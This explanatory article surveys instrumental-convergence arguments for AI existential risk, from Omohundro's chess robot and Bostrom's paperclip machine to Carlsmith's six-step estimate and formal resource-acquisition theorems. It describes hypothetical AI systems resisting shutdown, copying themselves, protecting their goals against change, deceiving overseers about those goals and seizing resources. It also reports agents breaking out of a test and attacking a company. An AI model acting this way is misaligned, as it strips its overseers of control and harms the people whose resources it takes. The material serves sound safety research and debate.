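# Resource competition and instrumental convergence in analyses of AI existential risk

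## The argument from resources and its terms

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims would share certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it supports the worry that a highly capable system with a harmless-looking purpose could compete with people for energy, land, materials and money, and that people could lose. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on the argument since 2008, usually imagining systems far more capable than any they could examine, and critics have disputed several parts of it.

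### Agents, goals and resources

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and acts in the way it expects will serve those goals. Tarsney adds that a large language model is not much of an agent on its own. It becomes part of one when the software around it takes a user's objective, has the model draw up a plan, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

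Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, requires only that a system's behaviour be close enough to planning that an observer can predict it by treating it as planning. Planning here means using a model of the world to choose actions that lead to favoured outcomes. A thermostat does not meet this standard, but AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does, even though it models only the board.

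A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. An experiment that Carlsmith describes shows the difference. OpenAI, an AI company, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, but neither team earned any for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to shut the seekers out with blocks. When the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, the hiders learned to reach the ramp first and lock it inside with them. Controlling the blocks and ramps had become useful to both teams. The experiment is only modest evidence, since nobody knows how much planning went on inside these agents, and the experimenters seem to have set out to see whether tool use would emerge and did not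 try to train it away.

Blocks and ramps were resources in that small world, while in the real world resources are the energy, matter, land, computing capacity and money that an agent can use to pursue its goals. Power is a broader term for an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Resources, information and better reasoning all increase an agent's power, and an agent that no longer exists has none.

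The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates, like Stephen Omohundro's earlier ones, include survival, keeping final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

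Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A highly intelligent machine might, for example, have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't address which would be easy to build.

If both claims hold, someone who knows nothing about a machine's final goals can still predict some of its behavior, but cannot assume that its intelligence will make it kind.

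An AI system is misaligned when it has goals that its designers did not intend and that are bad from a human point of view. A trading program that tries to make money for its owner but misjudges a share price is incompetent, not misaligned, because it has the right goal. Not every misaligned system threatens humanity. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. The other town may suffer badly, but the harm is limited to what the system could already affect, because it does not break into extra computers to improve its calculations or resist the engineers who come to take it off the grid.

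### Harm without hostility

The argument does not require a machine that hates people. Physicist Stephen Hawking illustrated this in a 2015 public question session, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project bears ants no ill will, but if the reservoir will flood a valley with an anthill in it, the ants drown. Another physicist, Max Tegmark, tells the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. The engineers need the valley for their goal and give the ants' interests no weight in the decision.

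Ants cannot stop a dam, so the comparison leaves out people's ability to switch a machine off, retrain it or build a rival to it. Carlsmith emphasizes this ability. He argues that harming people who threaten an AI system's objectives or compete with it for power and resources may be useful to the system, even if it has no use for the atoms in their bodies.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such an event. Extinction would qualify. One example in Tarsney is a machine that kills everyone by converting all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people die. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which are not extinct but whose fate is largely up to humans, even though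 no single person or institution rules the world.

The comparison also shows why the argument does not depend on one all-powerful machine. Many AI systems that compete and bargain with one another could exclude people just as thoroughly.

Tarsney observes that power-seeking could lead to catastrophe in several ways. Human loss of control might itself be the catastrophe. A machine might gain power without much violence and then use it for a final goal that has no place for people, as in the paperclip example. Or the machine's surest way to gain and keep power might be to kill or enslave anyone who could later challenge it.

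### Six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith set out the path from capable machines to catastrophe as six claims about the years up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims are true. The short names in the table come from the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, who uses them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) to show where the argument depends on instrumental convergence.

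| Step | Claim | Probability (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People become able, at a bearable cost, to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that plan, and that understand what power would do for them | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% |
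| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and using low and high guesses for each step gave him results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He wrote before language models began to drive agents of the kind Tarsney describes, so the first two figures are probably the most outdated. The trillion dollars in the fourth step indicates the scale of the damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Disempowerment is a separate step because humanity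 could suffer damage on that scale and remain in charge.

Resources matter in the middle steps of the argument. The steps about possibility and incentives concern what engineers can build and what companies and governments would gain from it. Whether the outcome is a catastrophe is a value judgement, and Thorstad mentions people who would dispute it, for instance on the ground that wiser and more numerous successors might replace humanity.

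Instrumental convergence applies directly to power-seeking. A misaligned system would gather money, computing capacity and infrastructure because they help with whatever its goal is. Thorstad points out that alignment difficulty also depends on convergence, because one reason to expect difficulty is that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve.

Whether AI systems could disempower humans then depends on how many resources they could acquire and how much opposition they would face. Carlsmith examines each type of resource, including computing capacity, money, automated factories and human labour, and describes the obstacles to acquiring and using them. A chip factory costs billions of dollars. Large-scale manufacturing and research need buildings and equipment that are hard to hide. Other AI systems, some of them working properly, may help people detect and resist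 a misaligned one.

The steps that involve resources are also the most doubtful. The probabilities for possibility, incentives and catastrophe multiply to about one half, whereas those for alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment multiply to about one tenth. But the 40 per cent for alignment difficulty mostly reflects uncertainty about how hard it will be for engineers to train bad tendencies out of a system, and hardly reflects any doubt that money and computers are useful.

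For the same reason, Carlsmith states convergence more narrowly than Bostrom does. He applies it to systems that are already misaligned, capable and aware of what power can do, and he expects such systems to seek power by default when they plan towards a bad objective. This is an empirical claim that could be false. The grid controller might scheme on behalf of its favourite town without ever considering plans to gain power, because training had steered it away from them. But it would then have to pass over a useful option every time, despite being able to recognise it, and Carlsmith doubts that engineers could easily produce a system that does this.

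### Three questions about resources

Thorstad separates three claims that other writers tend to treat as one. The first is that power helps with many goals, the second is that agents will pursue it, and the third is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The six-step argument needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

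Carlsmith had answered a related objection, that most humans do not seem especially hungry for power, by pointing to how much effort gaining power takes. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A machine far more capable than its human rivals might be able to gain a good deal of power easily. Crossing a street differs from robbing a bank, however, because it hurts nobody. An answer has to consider both how easily the machine could get more resources and what it values besides the goal they serve.

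Power stations, mines and chip factories rely on people to run and repair them. Carlsmith expects a misaligned AI system to find automated infrastructure much easier to control than infrastructure that needs human workers, whom it would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten. While the system depended on human workers, it would have a reason to keep at least some people alive. Self-sufficient AI, which is AI joined to mines, factories, power plants and robots so that it can maintain and expand itself without human labour, would not have that reason. Even full dependence would do little to protect people from disempowerment, because an AI system that needed their labour could still deny them political power.

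An AI that doesn't depend on Earth's conditions might compete less with people, but it would also lack their selfish reason to keep Earth habitable. Habitability is the range of temperature, air, water and sunlight within which humans can live. Bostrom remarks that an artificial mind need not care about food, air or temperature for their own sake, and its hardware may tolerate conditions that would kill a person. Carlsmith lists sufficient indifference to food, water, air and climate among the ways AI systems could destroy people, alongside biological and nuclear weapons. Machines could also compete with people for resources without sharing their needs, just as the engineers at the dam had no use for anything ants live on but flooded the valley because they had another use for the ground. Independence from air and mild weather would make machines safer for people only if they had no comparable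 use for the land, energy and matter on which people depend.

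## A machine with a single goal: Omohundro and Bostrom

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early example of how a harmless goal could lead a machine to seize resources. He suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Land and electricity would be useful to the program only as means to a proof. But searching for a proof takes computation, which requires hardware and power, and a machine whose only goal is the proof has no reason to leave any of these to anyone else.

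The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that much more ordinary goals would have similar effects. He described a set of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom, who built on this work four years later, avoids the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with much else they want, and that nobody would normally call this a drive.

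### The chess robot

Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in Memphis, after a speaker on military robots joked that the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro replies that even a chess robot could be dangerous. He predicts that unless its designers are very careful, a powerful enough robot will try to play chess by stopping people from unplugging it, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. To him, it doesn't matter what the goal is or whether engineers built the system from neural networks or theorem provers.

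Self-preservation is the simplest case. A chess-playing robot can't play once someone switches it off, so by its own standard it should prevent this. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls that his nine-year-old nephew followed this reasoning easily, while some people at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. Bostrom argues more carefully that an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, which gives the agent some reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. This assumes that the agent knows people can switch it off and has some way to stop them. AlphaGo, which models only the board, doesn't meet these conditions.

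Because software can copy itself, Bostrom thinks an agent might care little about which copy survives, provided its goal does. According to *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, an AI might even destroy itself so that a more capable one with the same goals can take over.

The agent therefore has most reason to protect the goal itself. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, so that it works against everything it had cared about. An agent would resist smaller changes too. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well because it would then play less chess.

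This reasoning assumes that an agent judges any change by the goals it has now. One exception is that an agent may gain from acquiring a new goal if its rivals can see that it has done so. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that deters others by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. These two cases could matter a good deal in a world with many comparable machines, though Omohundro regards his exceptions as odd cases.

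Self-improvement follows from the same logic. A better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so Omohundro expects it to rewrite its own software, after studying itself closely enough to be sure that its goal will stay the same. He doubts that programmers can prevent this. If they block access to the code, the machine will try to get around the block. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it may build another machine to do the work.

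Omohundro also expects self-improvement to make machines more consistent. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so travels in circles, wasting time and energy. He draws on a theorem from economics that an agent is open to such losses unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Competitors correct only the inconsistencies they can currently exploit, whereas a machine that inspects its own code could look for all of them. An agent that maximises expected utility will take any gain, however small, if nothing better is available.

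Bostrom is less sure that agents would go so far. An agent loses little by holding incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and correcting them takes effort. More intelligence is worth having only if its benefits outweigh the resources it takes. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Thorstad adds, citing work by the philosopher Adam Bales, that artificial agents may not be well described as maximisers of expected utility.

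### How much a machine could use

Omohundro argues that an agent will seek more space, time, matter and usable energy because they help with almost any goal, and that the agent has no prior concern about whom it hurts in getting them. The lack of concern is an assumption about the machine, separate from the fact that resources are useful. Omohundro's chess robot is indifferent to people because its designers gave it a goal that mentions only chess.

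Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be unlikely to settle for just enough hardware to run its own mind. People gather far more than they need to live on, much of it for status, mates and influence. A superintelligence with no society to impress would lack these motives, but it could still use more computers to think faster and for longer, and more matter to build backups and defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

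He also expects expansion to take fewer resources over time. An agent able to make a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds, could begin to colonise a large part of the observable universe with a single successful launch. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the matter of other star systems to work out how best to arrange that planet and to protect it.

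This argument assumes advanced technology and no rivals of equal power. Bostrom accepts that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily collect them or turn them into something useful. If an agent starts late, its rivals may already have taken everything within reach. An AI system that has to rent computers at market prices is much closer to these cases than to the agent that builds probes.

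In this argument, people are possible threats to the machine and physical resources for it. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with humanity as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once.

### A million paperclips

The best-known example of a machine with a single goal is one that makes paperclips. Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky both used it in 2003. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal and more factories. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the machine might not stop even with the obvious remedy of a fixed target, such as one million paperclips.

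His reason is that a reasonable machine never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine scores 1 if there are at least a million good paperclips and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is the probability that it has met the target. It has made what looks like a million and puts that probability at 99.9 per cent. If it stops there, its expected score is 0.999. A recount that let it find and fix nine out of ten possible shortfalls would raise the expected score to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009.

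A second recount of the same quality would add 0.00009, and a third 0.000009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and a machine with no other goal has no better action to take. Bostrom had made the same argument in 2012 about an agent whose goal is just 32 paperclips. It keeps testing and acquiring resources for the tests, so long as this has no downside for it and no other action has higher expected utility. In the book he calls the outcome infrastructure profusion, in which a machine turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, to humanity's detriment.

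In this example, however, the motive is weak, because all the recounts together can add at most 0.001 to the machine's expected score. If fighting people for their factories had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the paperclips for good, the machine would do better to leave the factories alone. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible could accept a much higher risk because it has much more to gain. A finite target therefore gives people some protection while they can still fight back, but little once the machine can safely take the resources it seeks.

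### Goals that let a machine stop

A penalty on effort would end the recounts. If each one subtracted 0.0001 on the same scale, the first would still be worth making, but the second would not. Bostrom allows for goals of this kind. His argument about the million paperclips does not apply if the goal penalises plans with excessively wide effects on the world.

The limit is hard to specify. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on such failures, one reader proposed capping the machine's energy and computing cycles, drawing a boundary around the area it may touch, and allowing it to be only 89 to 95 per cent certain. The same reader conceded that Bostrom discusses very similar ideas and still expects constraining the machine to be extremely difficult. Allowing it to be less than certain, for example, removes the reward for further checking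 but does not rule out a wasteful plan, since a machine that accepts any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success might pick one that strips a continent of its resources.

A short horizon removes the reason to invest. A machine that cares only about how many paperclips exist at six o'clock this evening gains nothing from a mine that will open next year. Gradual discounting, in which an agent values resources less the later they arrive, removes that reason less reliably. Bostrom concludes that discounting would not eventually make an agent stop sending out probes, because it shrinks the present value of both the resources a far-future launch would use and those the probe would bring in. A very high discount rate could still discourage large investments from the start. But companies want AI systems for projects that take months or years, so they have a reason not to build machines with very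 short horizons.

Having several goals limits how much a machine takes only if taking too much would set back one of those goals. If Omohundro's chess robot also valued checkers, it would want computers for both games. A machine that also cared about the people living where the computers would go might leave those people alone.

### From useful resources to catastrophe

This last possibility is central to Thorstad's critique. He separates three claims about power: that it is useful (Goal Realization), that agents will pursue it (Goal Pursuit), and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).

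Bostrom's definition moves in a single sentence from the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization) to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad objects that an agent has many goals and cares how pursuing one affects the others, which is why he would not rob a bank. He also thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could achieve it.

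Summaries of the argument can hide these differences. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presents instrumental convergence as the thesis that all superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible. Bostrom's 2012 definition refers to many agents, not all, and does not specify how many resources they would seek. He argues separately, though, that a superintelligence without rivals would, under an extremely wide range of final goals, have reason to acquire resources without limit.

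Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, makes a similar objection with the example of a father. Without any power he could not look after his children, but it does not follow that more power is always better for him, however much he already has. Svarc argues that to predict destruction, one would have to show the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is a system's best way to achieve everything it cares about, even if this destroys humanity.

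Defenders of the argument often try to complete it by predicting that engineers will build misaligned machines. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment is not enough. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much has a goal that people would not want it to have, but this gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. The machine would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or care about something else so much that it would disempower humans to get it.

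Engineers could create such a machine by giving it a mis-specified reward, one that only roughly matches what they want. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low and learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs.

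Thorstad thinks stories like Russell's depend on engineers having to write goals as simple formulas. Language models are much better at interpreting what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it answered that it would not, because this would cause unnecessary harm.

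Goal misgeneralisation is another route, in which a system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training but bad behaviour in new situations. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started to collect keys and ignore the chests once keys were plentiful. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake, and he finds no known example that comes close to what a catastrophe would require. Svarc examines cases collected by Rohin Shah and colleagues and finds them similarly mild. In one, a model that evaluates algebraic expressions asks the user a needless question before it answers. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the problem, so the collection gives little idea of how often it would occur in practice.

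Bostrom answers the point about understanding with an example, given in the reading-group guide, in which people ask a machine to make them smile and it manipulates their facial muscles. The machine knows what they meant, but its goal is the smile. Similarly, GPT-4o's reply is good evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence of what a system would do if it were pursuing a goal over months with tools and little supervision. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, which is a reason to test how systems act separately from what they say in conversation.

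Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales that a misaligned system may have an incentive to deceive people about its goals. A system that planned to disempower humanity would have good reason to give the answer GPT-4o gave. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment may escape detection, but replies that this does not show it would be severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

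Carlsmith's version of the argument avoids part of the objection because it requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns a wide range of agents. If companies deploy enough systems, a rare fault might be sufficient. But the prediction depends on how often training produces machines with such extreme priorities and how reliably people catch them. Omohundro and Bostrom hoped to predict a machine's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its goals, and their reasoning can't be used to estimate those rates.

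Omohundro and Bostrom's argument still holds for the machine they describe, despite Thorstad's critique. If a system plans in the real world, has an open-ended goal, gives no weight to people and can gather resources easily and safely, it has good reason to keep gathering them. The informal argument does not establish that developers are likely to build such a system. Omohundro's definition of a drive already allows for designers who counteract it. Whether ordinary training does so reliably is an empirical question that neither Omohundro's chess robot nor Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o can settle.

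## A model of an agent that takes resources from regions it does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro's informal argument about resources into a mathematical model. They wanted to test, among other views, Frank Tipler's assertion that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. The agent in their model is free to ignore the region where people live, and they worked out when it would do so. An agent that does not care about that region leaves it alone only when taking resources there would not yield more than it uses, or when the agent has no use for the surplus.

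### Regions, actions and a shared pool

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, every region is in some state, and the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action chosen for it.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter and technology. At each step it assigns parts of the pool to different regions, and what it assigns to a region determines what it can do there. An action may use up the resources the agent put in, return them, or return more. The returned resources and any the agent kept in reserve form the pool for the next step.

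The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region, U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), where sᵢ is the state of region i when the agent stops. The agent follows a plan with the highest total utility among those its resources allow. It is indifferent to a region h if U_h is the same for every state of h. Even if people live in h, anything an indifferent agent does there, from farming to demolition, affects its utility only through the resources it gains.

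Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if every action in it returns at least the resources it used, and at least one action returns something new. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate at least that much. The formal definition is stricter than the example, since solar panels meet it only if a single action is long enough to include both making the panels and recovering the energy.

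### The theorem and its proof

Let u be the highest total the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from h. The main theorem then has three conditions:

1. There is a plan b for the other regions that does better, so U(b) > u.
2. There is a cheap lunch c in h whose surplus provides the extra resources that b needs.
3. While it runs, c uses only resources that b leaves idle.

If these conditions hold and the agent is indifferent to h, every optimal plan includes at least one action in h that yields new resources.

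To prove this, let k be the constant value of U_h. The agent can carry out b and c together, for a score of U(b) + k. Now take any plan e that gains nothing new from h. It has to manage with the resources of the other regions, so it scores at most u + k. Therefore

U(b) + k > u + k ≥ U(e),

and e is not optimal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the result will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious, but it is useful because it spells out the conditions under which the conclusion holds. The result guarantees only one action that yields resources. That action need not strip the region bare or even hurt anyone, so building a solar farm in an empty desert would count.

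### A factory, an asteroid and an island

Suppose there are three regions: a factory, an asteroid and an inhabited island. The agent cares only about how many paperclips the factory makes, and each paperclip takes one unit of energy. The agent starts with 10 units. Mining the asteroid uses 5 units and returns 25. Mining the island uses 4 units and returns 10 in one case and 3 in another. The asteroid and the island can each be mined once.

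| Plan | Paperclips if the island returns 10 | Paperclips if the island returns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mine nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Mine the asteroid | 30 | 30 |
| Mine the island | 16 | 9 |
| Mine both | 36 | 29 |

In the first case, the agent mines both the asteroid and the island. The asteroid offers a surplus of 20 units and the island only 6, but the agent has no reason to choose between them. Plentiful resources elsewhere therefore protect the island only if pursuing them leaves the agent unable to mine the island as well, which answers Tipler. In the second case, mining the island would bring a net loss of one unit, so the agent leaves it alone.

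If the factory could make no more than 30 paperclips, the island's surplus would be useless. Mining both places would then score the same as mining only the asteroid. Another theorem, which covers such ties, states that when a cheap lunch fits in with an optimal plan, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.

The example assumes that energy from the island is as useful as energy already at the factory. If more than 60 per cent of the island's 10 units were lost in transport, fewer than 4 would arrive and mining would no longer be worthwhile.

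The agent's choice also depends on how much time it has. An agent that starts with 5 units can mine the asteroid first and the island afterwards, ending with 31 paperclips instead of 25. The model counts only the final state and lets the agent add steps without penalty. With time for only one round of mining, the agent would choose the asteroid and leave the island alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that an agent would gain no net resources by taking them from Earth, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. But that figure is the total energy received, and the theorem depends on what remains after subtracting the resources consumed in collecting and using it.

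### An agent that cares a little

Complete indifference is a strong assumption, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares relax it in a third theorem. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of h. If U(b) > u + Δ, and the other conditions are unchanged, every optimal plan still takes resources from h.

Suppose the agent values an untouched island as much as one paperclip. Leaving it alone scores 30 + 1 = 31, and mining it scores 36, so the agent mines it. If the agent valued the island at seven paperclips, leaving it alone would score 37, so the agent would not mine it. But even then, it would mine the island if better technology raised the surplus from 6 units to 600.

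Placing a small positive value on the island can be enough to protect it if extra paperclips soon add little to the agent's score. Suppose each paperclip after the thirtieth is worth a tenth as much as the earlier ones. The island's 6 units then add only 0.6 to the score, so the agent leaves the island alone if it values it as much as one of the earlier paperclips.

An agent may interfere with a region even if it cares a lot about that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of m cells, each marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the number of 1s, with each region weighted by how much the agent cares about it.

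If the agent gives region h zero weight and there are at least m zeros elsewhere, it burns every cell in h, or all but one. If it left more, it could burn another and use the energy to make a 1 somewhere it cares about. If h has positive weight, the agent turns some cells into 1s and burns others, leaving at most one 0. People who lived in h and valued a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose that pattern in both cases.

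*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a case between indifference and full agreement, in which designers include some of the things people value in a machine's objective and leave out the rest. All of these things compete for a limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, everything left out ends at its lowest possible level. If any omitted thing were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources for something in its objective.

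One example is a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four amounts, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If diversity and well-being fell to zero, a system that optimises only revenue and engagement would raise each of those to about 7.1, and the total would drop to about 14.

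This is a more ordinary mistake than building a machine that does not care about people, and it can be corrected. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can benefit from the machine if they revise its objective at regular intervals as conditions change. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model keeps the same utility function throughout.

### Inhabitants who fight or bargain

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources "are never detrimental" because they can only give an agent more freedom of action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the condition behind this claim. If an agent gains new plans without giving anything up, and all its old plans remain available with their values unchanged, its best plan is at least as good as before. In practice, acquiring resources can take time, change the environment and provoke a response, so the old plans may not remain available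 or keep their values.

The model limits how much the islanders' response can affect the agent. They can make mining less productive, for example by fighting hard enough that it uses more than 10 units. But they cannot touch the agent's reserves, and events on the island affect the factory only through the agent's pool. The agent therefore loses at most what it put into a failed attempt. Suppose instead that mining the island carried a one-in-five chance of retaliation that destroyed the factory and everything it had made. The expected number of paperclips would fall from 36 to 28.8, and the agent would do better to take only the asteroid's energy.

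Some writers, including Mark Waser, have argued that advanced machines would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this only if the machine gains more from trade than from force. They think that is a reasonable assumption when the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) studies this middle range of power using a model from the study of war. In the model, fighting destroys resources, so there is always some division that both sides would prefer to a fight. On the island, using force would consume 4 of the agent's units and leave it with a surplus of 6. If the islanders hand over 7 units without a fight, the agent gets more than it would by force, and the islanders keep 3.

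Goldstein nevertheless thinks war between humans and AI systems is relatively likely. The two sides may disagree about who would win, and a growing imbalance of power makes promises hard to trust. Suppose the agent would use up 4 units by taking the resources by force now, but expects to use up only 0.1 next year. It will then have a reason to demand nearly everything, and the islanders know this when they make the first deal. A bargain will still be possible next year, but it could leave them at most 0.1 units. Goldstein excludes machines dramatically stronger than people from his analysis, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting.

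### An agent that finds the best plan

The agent in the model always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede makes it more or less omniscient. It is also outside the universe it acts on, so thinking uses none of its energy. If working out how to mine the island took 7 units of computing, mining would not be worthwhile, because the surplus is only 6.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a powerful system that only approximates this kind of agent would probably take the same resources if it could figure out how. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how capable a system would have to be or what it would do before it became that capable. They leave this question to later research and say that the model is not suited to answering it.

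### What the theorems can support

Tarsney thinks the model is too specific to support a general claim about instrumental convergence. Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals and situations, whereas the theorems assume separate regions and particular rules for how resources grow. The model also restricts the agent's goals, because utility is a sum over regions and so what happens in one region cannot change how much another matters. For example, no such sum can represent the goal of leaving at least one of two islands unspoilt.

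Tarsney also objects that theorems of this kind assume agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards over time. The later theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues do assume this, but the agent in this model cares only about the final state.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the danger comes from the agent's indifference to people. He finds it unsurprising that such an agent would treat people badly, and compares this to how he treats coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. The agent in the main theorem, like Omohundro's chess robot, is indifferent by assumption, so the theorem gives no evidence that real machines would be indifferent.

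The third theorem applies to agents that do care about these regions, but Thorstad points out that moving resources from one place to another is often harmless or even right. For the predicted catastrophe to occur, the agent would have to find a trade that takes enough resources to disempower humanity permanently and that it still considers worthwhile. The theorem does not show that such trades are likely.

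Thorstad adds that someone has to choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and designers could give the human region a high one so that resources flow towards people. This works if the agent's idea of a good state for the region matches people's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a mismatch because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, but Thorstad notes that their theorems do not establish this claim. Setting the weight may also be harder than he suggests, because AI systems learn their goals in training, as Goldstein points out.

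Thorstad also proposes a simple safeguard. The agent would estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by γ or γ². Suppose it puts γ at 0.9 for mining the island and at 1 for leaving it alone. Multiplying by γ gives 32.4 for mining both places, which is still more than the 30 for leaving the island alone. Multiplying by γ² gives about 29.2, so the agent leaves the island alone. But if the island returned 30 units instead of 10, mining both would score about 45 even with γ², and the agent would mine the island.

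In his other version, the agent ignores any action whose γ falls below a fixed threshold, so the protection does not weaken as the yield grows. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent would leave the island alone no matter how much energy was there. The protection depends on whether the agent estimates γ accurately and whether its designers can make it obey the rule.

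## Theorems on shutdown, options and power

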